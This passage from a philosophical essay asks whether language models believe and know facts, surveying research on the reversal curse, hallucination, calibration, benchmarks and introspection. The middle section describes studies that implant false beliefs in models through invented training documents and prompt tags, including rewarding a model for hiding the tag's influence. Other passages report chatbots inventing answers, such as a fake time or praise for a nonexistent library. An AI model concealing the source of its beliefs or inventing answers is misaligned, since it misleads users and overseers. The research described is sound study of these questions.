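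The philosopher Grace Helton proposes a condition much like Shanahan's, that a person believes something only if she can change her mind about it when given strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model adapts to the text of a conversation even though its weights stay fixed. They allow that Helton's condition might still exclude what is stored in the weights, in which case the model would have beliefs only while processing a prompt. A chatbot that nobody is using would then have no beliefs about Koraku-en, even though a person keeps her beliefs while she sleeps.

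### Rewording and reversing

A person who believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama will normally say so however the question is worded. Newer models are much more consistent in this way than BERT was, but they still have lapses. Millière and Buckner report that models which solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of old trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. This is probably because the familiar wording triggers the familiar answer even when the question has changed.

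People make mistakes of this kind too. They are more willing to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, and Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendency in language models. Nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs, so the dispute is about how much inconsistency is compatible with belief.

A stranger inconsistency is the reversal curse. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed on "B is A". We would expect a person who believes that the garden opposite Okayama Castle is Koraku-en to also believe that Koraku-en is the garden opposite Okayama Castle, since the two sentences state the same fact.

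But someone can believe a fact and still have trouble recalling it. Most people can say which letter comes after *q* much faster than which comes before it, and they don't have different beliefs about the alphabet in the two directions. The reversal curse also concerns facts that the training text states in only one direction, and text about a famous garden will mention the garden and the city in both orders. So the finding is a good reason to doubt that a network believes everything that follows trivially from a sentence it was trained on, but a weaker reason to doubt that it believes well-known facts. Later experiments on changing what a model has stored support this reading, because the variety of the training text mattered a great deal.

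### Changing a stored fact

Beliefs are connected. If a friend came to believe that Koraku-en was in Kyoto, she would also change her mind about which station to use and what else she could see on the same day. Researchers can test a model for this by giving it a false fact and checking whether its other answers change to fit.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, implanting them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. One of them was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the right temperature is about 350°F. They compared three methods:

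1. They stated the fact in the prompt, as persuasively as possible.
2. They altered selected weights directly, with an editing technique that replaces one answer with another.
3. They trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To test whether the model applied the false temperature elsewhere, they then asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Directly edited models did badly. The edit often changed one statement of the fact but not its consequences. The prompt and the invented documents both worked well for most facts, and the model used the false temperature in tasks that never mentioned it.

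The two successful methods gave different results when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had another model argue against the false claim over four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it, unless it was absurd. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

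Ordinary truth probes, which read the network's internal activity, generally classed the implanted falsehoods as true. Slocum and colleagues then used a smaller model to train stricter probes to distinguish implanted falsehoods from real facts. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended.

This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can have states that do much of what beliefs do. The false temperature affected answers on subjects that the training documents needn't have mentioned, and the model defended it. The implanted claims were false, so they weren't knowledge, but the result suggests that models can at least approach the belief condition. It also suggests that repeated exposure to a fact in many kinds of text, which is how a network ordinarily learns about famous gardens,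 produces something deeper than a link between two words. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a key reason the implanted claims spread so well.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Slocum and colleagues measured how closely an implanted fact resembled one that the model had learned in ordinary training. If models don't believe the ordinary facts, a close resemblance doesn't show that they believe the implanted ones. Second, a model can hold on to a claim under pressure without believing it in Helton's sense, which requires being able to give the claim up for good reasons. In a further test on a reasoning model, more thinking made hardly any difference, even with instructions to look for contradictions. A person who kept insisting on 450°F after all that would seem stubborn, though we would still say she believed it.

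In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating the relevant fact. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained model resisted challenges less well than models trained on a single fact.

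Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes, and it is hard to say more than that here. A person can suppose for the sake of argument that Koraku-en is in Kyoto, reason well from there, and drop the supposition when the argument is over. A state that lasts only as long as a line in the prompt seems closer to supposing than to believing. Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the network and found that words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up less in its middle layers than in the original model's, which is some evidence that the model was doing more than supposing. However, in a further stage they rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. This raised its scores but, as they admit, also made the scores less trustworthy, because they had trained the model on what they were measuring.

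### Whether a believer needs the concept of belief

Donald Davidson set a condition that looks at first much harder to meet. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose someone believes that she has a coin in her pocket, looks, and finds no coin. She is surprised.
2. To be surprised in this way, she has to notice that what she believed was false.
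3. So she has a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief.
4. Anything with a general stock of beliefs is open to surprises of this kind.

Davidson also thought that creatures get the concept of belief only by communicating with others about things they share. This implies that dogs and babies have no beliefs, which most people find hard to accept. A dog that barks up the wrong tree seems to believe that the cat is up there, and it can be startled to find the cat behind it without thinking about its own mistake. The second step of the argument is weak because a creature can apparently notice that the world isn't as it expected without thinking about the expectation itself.

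If Davidson is right, chatbots in some ways have a stronger claim to having beliefs than dogs do. They can use language and explain what a belief is. Suppose a coding agent expects a test to pass, runs it, sees it fail and writes that its assumption about the file was wrong. This looks much like the example of the woman and the coin. The agent and the programmer can also refer to the same program and correct each other about it, which is at least part of the shared world that Davidson required. It remains doubtful whether the agent has the concept of belief or only uses the word well, and some experiments are relevant to that question.

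### How models handle "I believe" and "I know"

For *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues wrote 1,000 short statements, half true and half false, and used each in 13 kinds of question about belief, knowledge and fact. They put the 13,000 questions to 15 models, including GPT-4o and members of the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

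A user wrote, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", and asked whether she believed this. GPT-4o replied that nobody could determine it, even though she had just said that she did. When a user's stated belief was true, models confirmed that the user held it 92.1% of the time on average. When it was false, they did so only 54.4% of the time. They did much better, at 80.7%, on beliefs held by a third person.

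That last figure makes it unlikely that the models didn't understand "believe", since the word means the same whoever the believer is. Engineers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, and the models may have treated an odd question about the user's belief as a request to check the claim. They still failed to answer the question, which would be serious in a counselling service, but the failure is weak evidence about their concept of belief.

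The results for "know" are more relevant to the concept of knowledge. Suzgun and colleagues found that models did not reliably apply the rule that only truths can be known, especially when one claim about knowledge was nested inside another, as in "James knows that Mary knows that the garden is open", which can be true only if the garden is open. Models also recognised 92.1% of true statements that began with "I know", compared with 85.7% of those without these words. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this difference to reliance on a verbal cue. The cue is reasonable, since people who say they know something are often right, but a model that relied on it would be easy to mislead.

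These tests measure whether a model understands the word "know", not whether it knows anything. A toddler can know where her shoes are long before she can answer questions about James and Mary, and a program could follow perfect rules for "know" and have no information about anything else. So a chatbot that gets the question about James wrong may still know where Koraku-en is. A poor grasp of these words is evidence against having beliefs, and therefore against knowing, only if one accepts a condition like Davidson's. The models in the study are also old now.

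### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and this speaker then denies having the belief. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the words aloud from a worksheet.

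Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on Moore's sentences about 200 everyday facts, such as whether a side gate is closed. They asked the models whether what a speaker called Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. When Robin was reading from a worksheet, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points if the models reasoned before answering and 40 if they didn't. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

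So the models respond to whether somebody is really asserting something. Zheng and colleagues then tried to find out whether the models do this by reasoning about Robin's state of mind. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and what she was doing. They asked each model how likely she was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked which situation she was probably in.

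The two sets of answers ought to match, because someone who hears a remark should consider the situations in which a speaker would make it. They matched completely in only 4 of the 24 cases, counting each model once with reasoning and once without. Many models judged that Robin would not say Moore's sentence if she disbelieved something despite good evidence for it, but then gave this situation as a possible explanation when she did say it. This may not always be a mistake, because an odd remark sometimes has only unlikely explanations. But some of the other situations, such as reading aloud, explained it better.

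Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". The written reasoning of some models supports this, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of cases. The support is only moderate, because written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, and the study included few of the largest models. A philosophy student who recognised the paradox from a lecture would also answer in much the same way, and no one would doubt that she had beliefs.

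Chatbots sometimes produce a sentence of Moore's kind about themselves. If one tells a user that Koraku-en is in Okayama and adds that, as a language model, it doesn't believe anything, the user may find this sensible, though it would be absurd coming from the stranger on the train. This may be because the user thinks the chatbot is doing something more like reading aloud than asserting. If it is, its answer doesn't express a belief. If the chatbot is asserting where the garden is, it has presented itself as believing what it says, and the disclaimer contradicts this. The disclaimer is poor evidence either way, because engineers can train a model to add it or leave it out.

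## Whether a model's correct answers are more than luck

Suppose that a chatbot does believe that Koraku-en is in Okayama. Its belief is true, but it isn't knowledge if the chatbot is right by accident. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a user who asked a commercial chatbot for the time in Tokyo. The chatbot answered 3:47 p.m., then apologised and withdrew the answer when the user pointed out that it had no access to the time. Even if the answer had been correct, nobody would say that the chatbot knew the time.

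### Two tests for an accident

Philosophers have two well-known tests for whether someone is right by accident. Applied to a chatbot that gives a true answer *p*, they are roughly these:

- The answer is *sensitive* if the chatbot would not have given it, by the same method, had *p* been false.
- The answer is *safe* if the chatbot could not easily have given a false answer by the same method.

Sensitivity is part of Robert Nozick's account of knowledge as tracking the truth. Ernest Sosa and others prefer safety, because sensitivity seems too strict. In Sosa's example, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her block of flats and believes it will soon be in the basement. If the bag had got stuck, she would still have believed this, so her belief isn't sensitive. But bags hardly ever get stuck, so her belief is safe, and most people would say she knows where the bag will be.

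To apply the first test to Koraku-en, we can suppose that the lord of Okayama who had the garden built in the late seventeenth century had built it in Kyoto instead. Guidebooks and maps would then presumably place it there, and a network trained on them would answer "Kyoto". The chatbot's answer is therefore sensitive, even though the chatbot is connected to the garden only through three centuries of other people's writing. The answer is probably safe as well, because so many texts give the same location that a misprint in one of them would make no difference.

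Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a rare fact, the birthday of a gardener called Mori who worked at Koraku-en. He was born on 14 March, and only one text in the training data, an obituary in a local newspaper, gives the date. The chatbot answers "14 March". If this was a guess, it fails both tests, because the chatbot would have guessed the same date for a man born in June.

If the network retained the date from the obituary, its answer is sensitive, because the obituary would have given a different date if Mori had been born on a different day. It is less clear that the answer is safe. A misprint in the obituary would have made it wrong. A network can also easily fail to retain a date that appeared once in its training data, and it might then have guessed. Whether that possibility counts against safety depends on whether recalling and guessing are the same method, which is hard to decide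 because a network does both by giving probabilities to tokens.

Answers can also be right nearly all the time and still not be very safe. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports an older study of a model that gave driving directions in New York with near-perfect accuracy. When the researchers closed some streets and added detours, its performance collapsed. The map they reconstructed from its answers contained many streets that don't exist. Streets close every day in New York, so the possibility of the model going wrong is not remote.

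### Why models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation of such errors has two parts, one covering pretraining and the other post-training.

The first part of their argument connects writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose somebody has to sort a pile of plausible statements, half of them valid and half of them errors. A bare model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

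error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here the error rate is how often the model generates an erroneous statement, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training data. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss. So a model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will produce wrong ones. If it sorts them at chance, its sorting error rate is one half, and the formula gives an error rate close to 1.

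Birthdays follow no pattern, so a network can't work out the ones it never saw. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a species new to her. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a bare model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

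The model may still get Mori's birthday right, because the expected errors could all concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. But the calculation is a reason to be more suspicious of a true answer about an obscure person than of one about a famous garden, since the model produces dates for people it has read about and for people it hasn't. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday.

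Their argument also assumes that the training text contains no errors, and they expect more hallucinations when it does. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, didn't refer to truth at all. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the body of documents from which the training text comes. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia wrongly put Koraku-en in Kyoto, "Kyoto" would be a fact and "Okayama" a hallucination. Whether a model that is faithful to its text is also right about the world depends on whether the people who wrote the text were right.

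But hallucination isn't inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) blames tests for chatbots still making things up after further training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but never lower it, as for a student in a multiple-choice exam. Nine of the ten popular tests it examines give no credit for admitting ignorance. The paper suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than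 90% likely to be right.

DeVilling blames the people who rate answers during training, who tend to prefer a fluent, confident reply to a hesitant one. He concludes that chatbots produce what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech that is indifferent to truth. He seems right about the incentive, but his conclusion goes too far, because raters also mark down answers they can see are false. And someone who doesn't care about the truth may still reach it by more than luck. A student who wants only good marks can know when a battle took place, if the right date earns the marks.

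### How often they do it

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The benchmark is from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently of their makers. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. Declining to answer carries no penalty. In the first results, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

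Models have improved a great deal since then. In an earlier 2026 edition of the results, Artificial Analysis reported a top accuracy of 57%. By September, its *AA-Omniscience* page showed Claude Fable 5.1 answering 67% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra with the best score, 44. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores aren't comparable with these.

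Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October version, shows how differently the best models behave when they lack an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. The net score appears from its description to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, in which case the model would have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right. By the same formula, it got about 59% of all the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

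When Fable gave a definite answer, it was right about three times in four, while Carbon was right more than nine times in ten. Fable got more questions right, but there is better reason to think that Carbon's correct answers were more than luck. A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, though. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly everything it couldn't answer.

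These figures come from questions chosen to be hard, so they say little about how often the same models would misplace a famous garden.

### Which process has to be reliable

A reliabilist would say the chatbot's answer about Koraku-en is more than luck if a reliable process produced it. But any answer can be described as the product of many processes, some broad and some narrow. Here are invented figures for one chatbot that has just answered "Okayama", with 90% as the standard for reliability.

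| What the chatbot was doing | How often it is right | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a factual question | 76% | No |
| Answering a question about Japanese geography | 94% | Yes |
| Answering a question about a Japanese garden | 85% | No |
| Answering a question about a famous Japanese garden | 97% | Yes |
| Answering a question about a garden called Korakuen | 80% | No |
| Answering this exact prompt | 99% | Yes |

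The chatbot does badly on Japanese gardens in general because most are small and little known, and on gardens called Korakuen because it confuses the one in Okayama with the one in Tokyo. All six rows correctly describe the same answer. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used this difficulty, known as the generality problem, to argue against reliabilism in 1998. It arises for people too. If someone recognises a friend across the street at dusk without her glasses, we can correctly describe her as using her eyesight, her eyesight at dusk, or her eyesight at dusk without her glasses.

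The whole model is too broad a unit for judging whether a correct answer is luck. On the original version of the Artificial Analysis benchmark, models from three different companies led in the six subject areas, so large differences between subjects are lost in a model's average. We don't judge people by their overall accuracy either, since someone who often gets dates wrong can still know where he lives.

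A process defined by the single prompt is too narrow. If the program around the network always picks the most probable token, the chatbot will normally give the same answer to the same prompt every time. A lucky guess that Mori was born on 14 March would then come from a process that is right 100% of the time. The process has to include some questions that the chatbot could get wrong.

Topics are in between, but they are partly arbitrary, since Mori's birthday and the location of Koraku-en are both facts about the same garden. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucination suggests a better grouping, by how well the training text covers a fact. The garden's location would then belong with the capitals of countries, and the birthday with other details from local obituaries. This grouping is less arbitrary because coverage is one of the main things that determine whether the network can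 get the answer right.

It still leaves out the row about gardens called Korakuen. A network may have been trained on thousands of mentions of both gardens and still confuse them when the user leaves out the city. Testers have to vary the question itself to find such weaknesses. One such test, AA-Symmetry from Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question contains a negation. This comes fairly close to measuring safety, but it covers only variations in the prompt and not, for instance, a misprint in a source.

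### Whether errors elsewhere matter

If coverage is the right basis for grouping questions, a chatbot can know where Koraku-en is even if it makes things up about obscure people. Paul's account allows for this, because she can apply her requirement of "proper use" to one kind of question at a time. But she needs to say how to pick the kind, because the requirement isn't definite until she does.

Paul's critics do not appeal to hallucination. Goddu and colleagues hold that even a chatbot that never made a mistake would know nothing. Falling error rates therefore help Paul show that chatbots meet her conditions, but they do not weaken her critics' objection that those conditions leave out what matters.

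Someone else could argue from hallucination by comparing it to the barn facades. Henry seems to be right by luck because the one real barn is surrounded by fakes, and a chatbot's true answers are also surrounded by convincing false ones. The comparison works well for Mori's birthday, because the chatbot could just as easily have been asked about some other gardener whose birthday it would have invented. It is weaker for Koraku-en, because the most similar questions are about other famous places, and the chatbot nearly always answers those correctly.

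People make things up too. Cappelen and Dever point out that adults remember events that never happened and see patterns in random data. The two philosophers imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans have no minds because they can't remember what happened 742 days ago. The aliens would be wrong, and it would also be wrong to conclude that a woman doesn't know her own address because she has a false memory of a childhood holiday.

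People and chatbots seem to present their guesses differently. Someone unsure of a birthday will often say "sometime in March, I think", partly because, as Kalai and colleagues remark, inventing birthdays quickly leads to embarrassment. Chatbots have spent more of their training on something like an exam. DeVilling imagines a model that is right on 35 of the 50 questions for which its internal confidence is 70%, but states every answer flatly. Its confidence matches its record exactly, but its users can't tell the shaky answers from the solid ones. This is a serious fault in an informant, but it doesn't make the solid answers lucky, though a user who relies on one may be lucky to have asked the right question. Experiments on models' confidence can test whether the models themselves can tell the two kinds of answer apart.

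### What could justify an answer

Externalists can treat reliability as enough. Anyone who thinks a knower also needs reasons has to find something that could serve as the chatbot's reasons, and the training text is an obvious candidate. The chatbot answers "Okayama" because thousands of people, most of them with good grounds, wrote that the garden is there. But the chatbot can't consult those texts, any more than Truetemp can inspect the device in his head. A person who has forgotten where she read about the garden can't consult her source either, but she could once have judged whether the book was trustworthy. As Kalai and colleagues note, a network may also repeat a popular misconception because many people wrote it down. Its training supports that misconception in much the same way as it supports a well-documented truth.

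The chatbot can also give reasons for its answer, but how much they support it depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing first, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The written steps probably made the difference, and anyone can check them. But one can't work out the location of a garden in steps. If the chatbot mentions the castle across the river, it is recalling a second fact by the same means as the first, which adds support only if the chatbot is less likely to be wrong about both together. A chatbot that invents facts can also invent reasons. When DeVilling asked a coding assistant to use a software library that doesn't exist, it wrote plausible code and praised the library's speed.

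Retrieved documents are the most promising candidate, because they resemble what a person would offer. An agent system that has found the garden's official website can cite it, and the user can open the page, but the citation works only if the page supports the answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that researchers in Switzerland and Germany tested models from around the beginning of 2026 on 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search.

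On the research questions, searching reduced this model's rate of incorrect references from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of claims that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. These models are no longer the best, and the questions were difficult, so current systems probably do better on simple ones. But the results show that a genuine citation justifies an answer only if the answer comes from what the document says.

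### A Gettier case with retrieved documents

An answer can follow faithfully from a good source and still be right by luck, as Gettier's cases suggest. Suppose a travel website has been accurate for years. One night a prankster breaks in and replaces the city on every garden's page with one drawn at random from a list of fifty. Koraku-en happens to get Okayama, the correct city. The next morning a user asks an agent system where the garden is. The agent reads "Okayama" on the page and gives that answer with a link to the site.

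The answer is true, and the agent has as good a reason for it as most people have for such things. But it isn't sensitive, because the page would have read "Okayama" even if the garden had been in Kyoto. It isn't safe either, since 49 of the 50 possible draws would have produced a false answer. Whether the process is reliable also depends on how we define it, since relying on this website has worked for years, but relying on it this morning works about one time in fifty. Someone who opened the page herself, with no other information about the garden, would be in the same position, so the case doesn't count against machines in particular.

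However, the agent's network may have learned from thousands of texts that Koraku-en is in Okayama. If the draw had given Kanazawa, the agent might then have noticed the conflict and opened a second website. Its answer was lucky if it would have repeated whatever was on the page, but not if it would have checked, because then it couldn't easily have been wrong.

Researchers can test which of these is true of the agent, whereas with a person we could only guess. They can replace "Okayama" with "Kanazawa" in the retrieved page, run the agent again from the same starting point, and see what it answers.

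## Whether models register what they know

A chatbot may state a well-founded answer and a guess in the same tone, but the network behind it could still distinguish them. If it does, it has some metacognition, since it tracks its own states. This matters to anyone who thinks a knower must be aware of knowing. Access awareness is a separate question, since it requires that the network can use a fact for reporting and reasoning.

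### Asking a model how likely it is to be right

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied bare models with up to 52 billion weights. They first tested calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse, because the models tended to avoid that option.

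Kadavath and colleagues then asked models to judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually too close to 50% to be useful. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general.

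Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them also helped. This makes sense, because a model that has written "Okayama" five times is less likely to be guessing than one that has written "Okayama", "Kyoto" and "Kanazawa".

P(True) is weaker evidence of metacognition than it sounds. Kadavath and colleagues point out that it concerns a fact about the world, whether an answer is correct, and that the model can't tell that the answer was its own. A model that judges answers well, like a teacher who marks other people's exams well, hasn't shown that it can tell what it knows.

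Their other measure, P(IK), comes closer. IK stands for "I know", and the model has to predict whether it will answer a question correctly before it sees any answer. The researchers added an output to the network and trained it on trivia questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question, and the output should have matched the share that were right, so 20 right answers meant about 0.67.

When a new trivia question that the model usually got right was paired with one it usually got wrong, P(IK) was higher for the first about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same output scored 69% on programming tasks and 61% on story completion. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document that helped with the question, as it should if it tracks what the model can answer at that moment.

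However, a model may be able to answer a question correctly without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, meaning a number divisible by a whole number other than 1 and itself. About three-quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picked a number from the range at random should have a P(IK) of about 0.75, even if it didn't know what "composite" means.

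### What further training does to confidence

When Kadavath and colleagues tested a model with further training on human preferences, its confidence looked badly miscalibrated. They weren't surprised, because this kind of training concentrates a model's probabilities on whatever earns the most reward. But a simple correction largely repaired the problem on three different tests. A network gives each option *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

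P(option *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. They raised it to 2.5. With two options, this reduces a confidence of 99% to about 86% and a confidence of 80% to about 64%, so the model is still more confident in the first answer than in the second. The training therefore seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information about which answers were doubtful. They warned that more intensive training might do damage that this correction can't repair.

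Engineers train chatbots much more intensively now than in 2022, so results from that year are a poor guide to the calibration of models in 2025 and 2026. Newer evidence mostly concerns whether models decline to answer. On Artificial Analysis's test, for example, when the models did not have the right answer, Claude Fable 5.1 was much more likely than Gemini 4 Carbon to give a wrong one instead of declining.

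This does not show that Fable is worse at registering its own ignorance. If, as Kalai and colleagues argue, most tests reward guessing, a model could register that it is unsure and answer anyway. A model could also decline often because engineers trained it to be cautious, even if it has little sense of which questions it can answer. To measure calibration, testers need the model's confidence in each answer as well as its rate of refusals.

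### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

One way around this problem is to look inside the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

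They found one feature that was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. The same two features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the real names activated the "known" feature.

To check whether the network uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them artificially. If *x* stands for the activity at the end of a name and *d* for the direction that corresponds to a feature, they replaced *x* with

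*x* + α*d*

where α sets the strength of the change. With the "unknown" feature strengthened, the smallest chat model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Asked about an invented player called Wilson Brown, the unaltered model declined. With the "known" feature strengthened, it made something up. The effects were weaker in larger models.

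The researchers found the features in the base model, although only the chat model had been trained to say when it lacks information. The later training apparently gave these existing features a new use. Even in the base model, they suppress the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name.

This is fairly good evidence of metacognition, because the signal tracks what the network itself can recall and affects what it does next. Ferrando and colleagues caution that it may be specific to recalling facts and doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge. The signal also concerns names rather than individual facts, so a network that recognises "Koraku-en" may still have no information about when its gardener Mori was born, and the familiar name might lead it to invent a date. Similarly, a question about something familiar can make people feel they know the answer when they don't.

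### Whether models notice changes inside them

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic more directly tested models' ability to report on their own states. He told a model that he might inject a "thought" into its activity. On some trials, he then added the pattern of activity for a particular concept. The model had to report whether it detected anything.

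*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the full wording of one such test, in which the model is told that half of the trials contain an injected thought and half are controls. Without the controls, a model that always claimed to notice an injected thought would be right every time.

Models could sometimes distinguish the two kinds of trial and name the concept. When Lindsey injected a pattern for "all caps", Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought immediately, before it had written anything from which it could have worked out what was influencing it. The model also described the thought as "overly intense", but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that such details may be embellishments prompted by the question.

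According to Fenoglio, Lindsey concludes that current models have a limited form of introspective awareness that is highly unreliable and depends on context. Fenoglio also cites Lindsey's remark that models have a playbook for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are.

### Whether self-report needs privileged access

People can normally find out what they are thinking in a way that nobody else can, which philosophers call privileged access. According to Fenoglio, researchers disagree about whether introspection in a model requires privileged access. Some require only that the internal state cause the model's report of it, and others only that the model describe itself reliably.

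A self-description can be accurate without privileged access. A chatbot might correctly tell a user that it probably can't give the gardener Mori's birthday because it has learned from articles that language models do badly on obscure dates. The user could have reached the same conclusion by reading the same articles. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with P(IK), which might reflect how hard a question is rather than whether this particular model can answer it.

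"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question correctly, reflects the individual model or only the question. The paper compared two models that were about equally capable but had learned from different text. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, and training a model on its own record rather than the other model's helped slightly. P(IK) therefore seems to contain some information about the individual model, but much of it could be information about the questions.

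The criticism has less force against Lindsey's experiments. Claude couldn't have learned from articles about language models which concept a researcher was about to inject, so if it names the concept far more often than chance, the information must have come from its own activity. However, injecting a pattern for "garden" also makes the word "garden" more likely, and a question about thoughts gives the word a natural place to appear, so the model could produce the right word without having detected anything. This wouldn't explain why it reports noticing a thought on the trials with an injection, unless the injection also makes it more inclined to say yes.

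Metacognition probably doesn't require privileged access to one's own mind. Someone can learn from years of quizzes that she mixes up Japanese cities, and she is then right to hesitate when asked which city Koraku-en is in. But a general estimate of her reliability isn't awareness that she knows a particular fact. A signal in a model that depends on the name in the question comes closer to such awareness, even if the model can't put it into words.

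### A workspace for what a model can report

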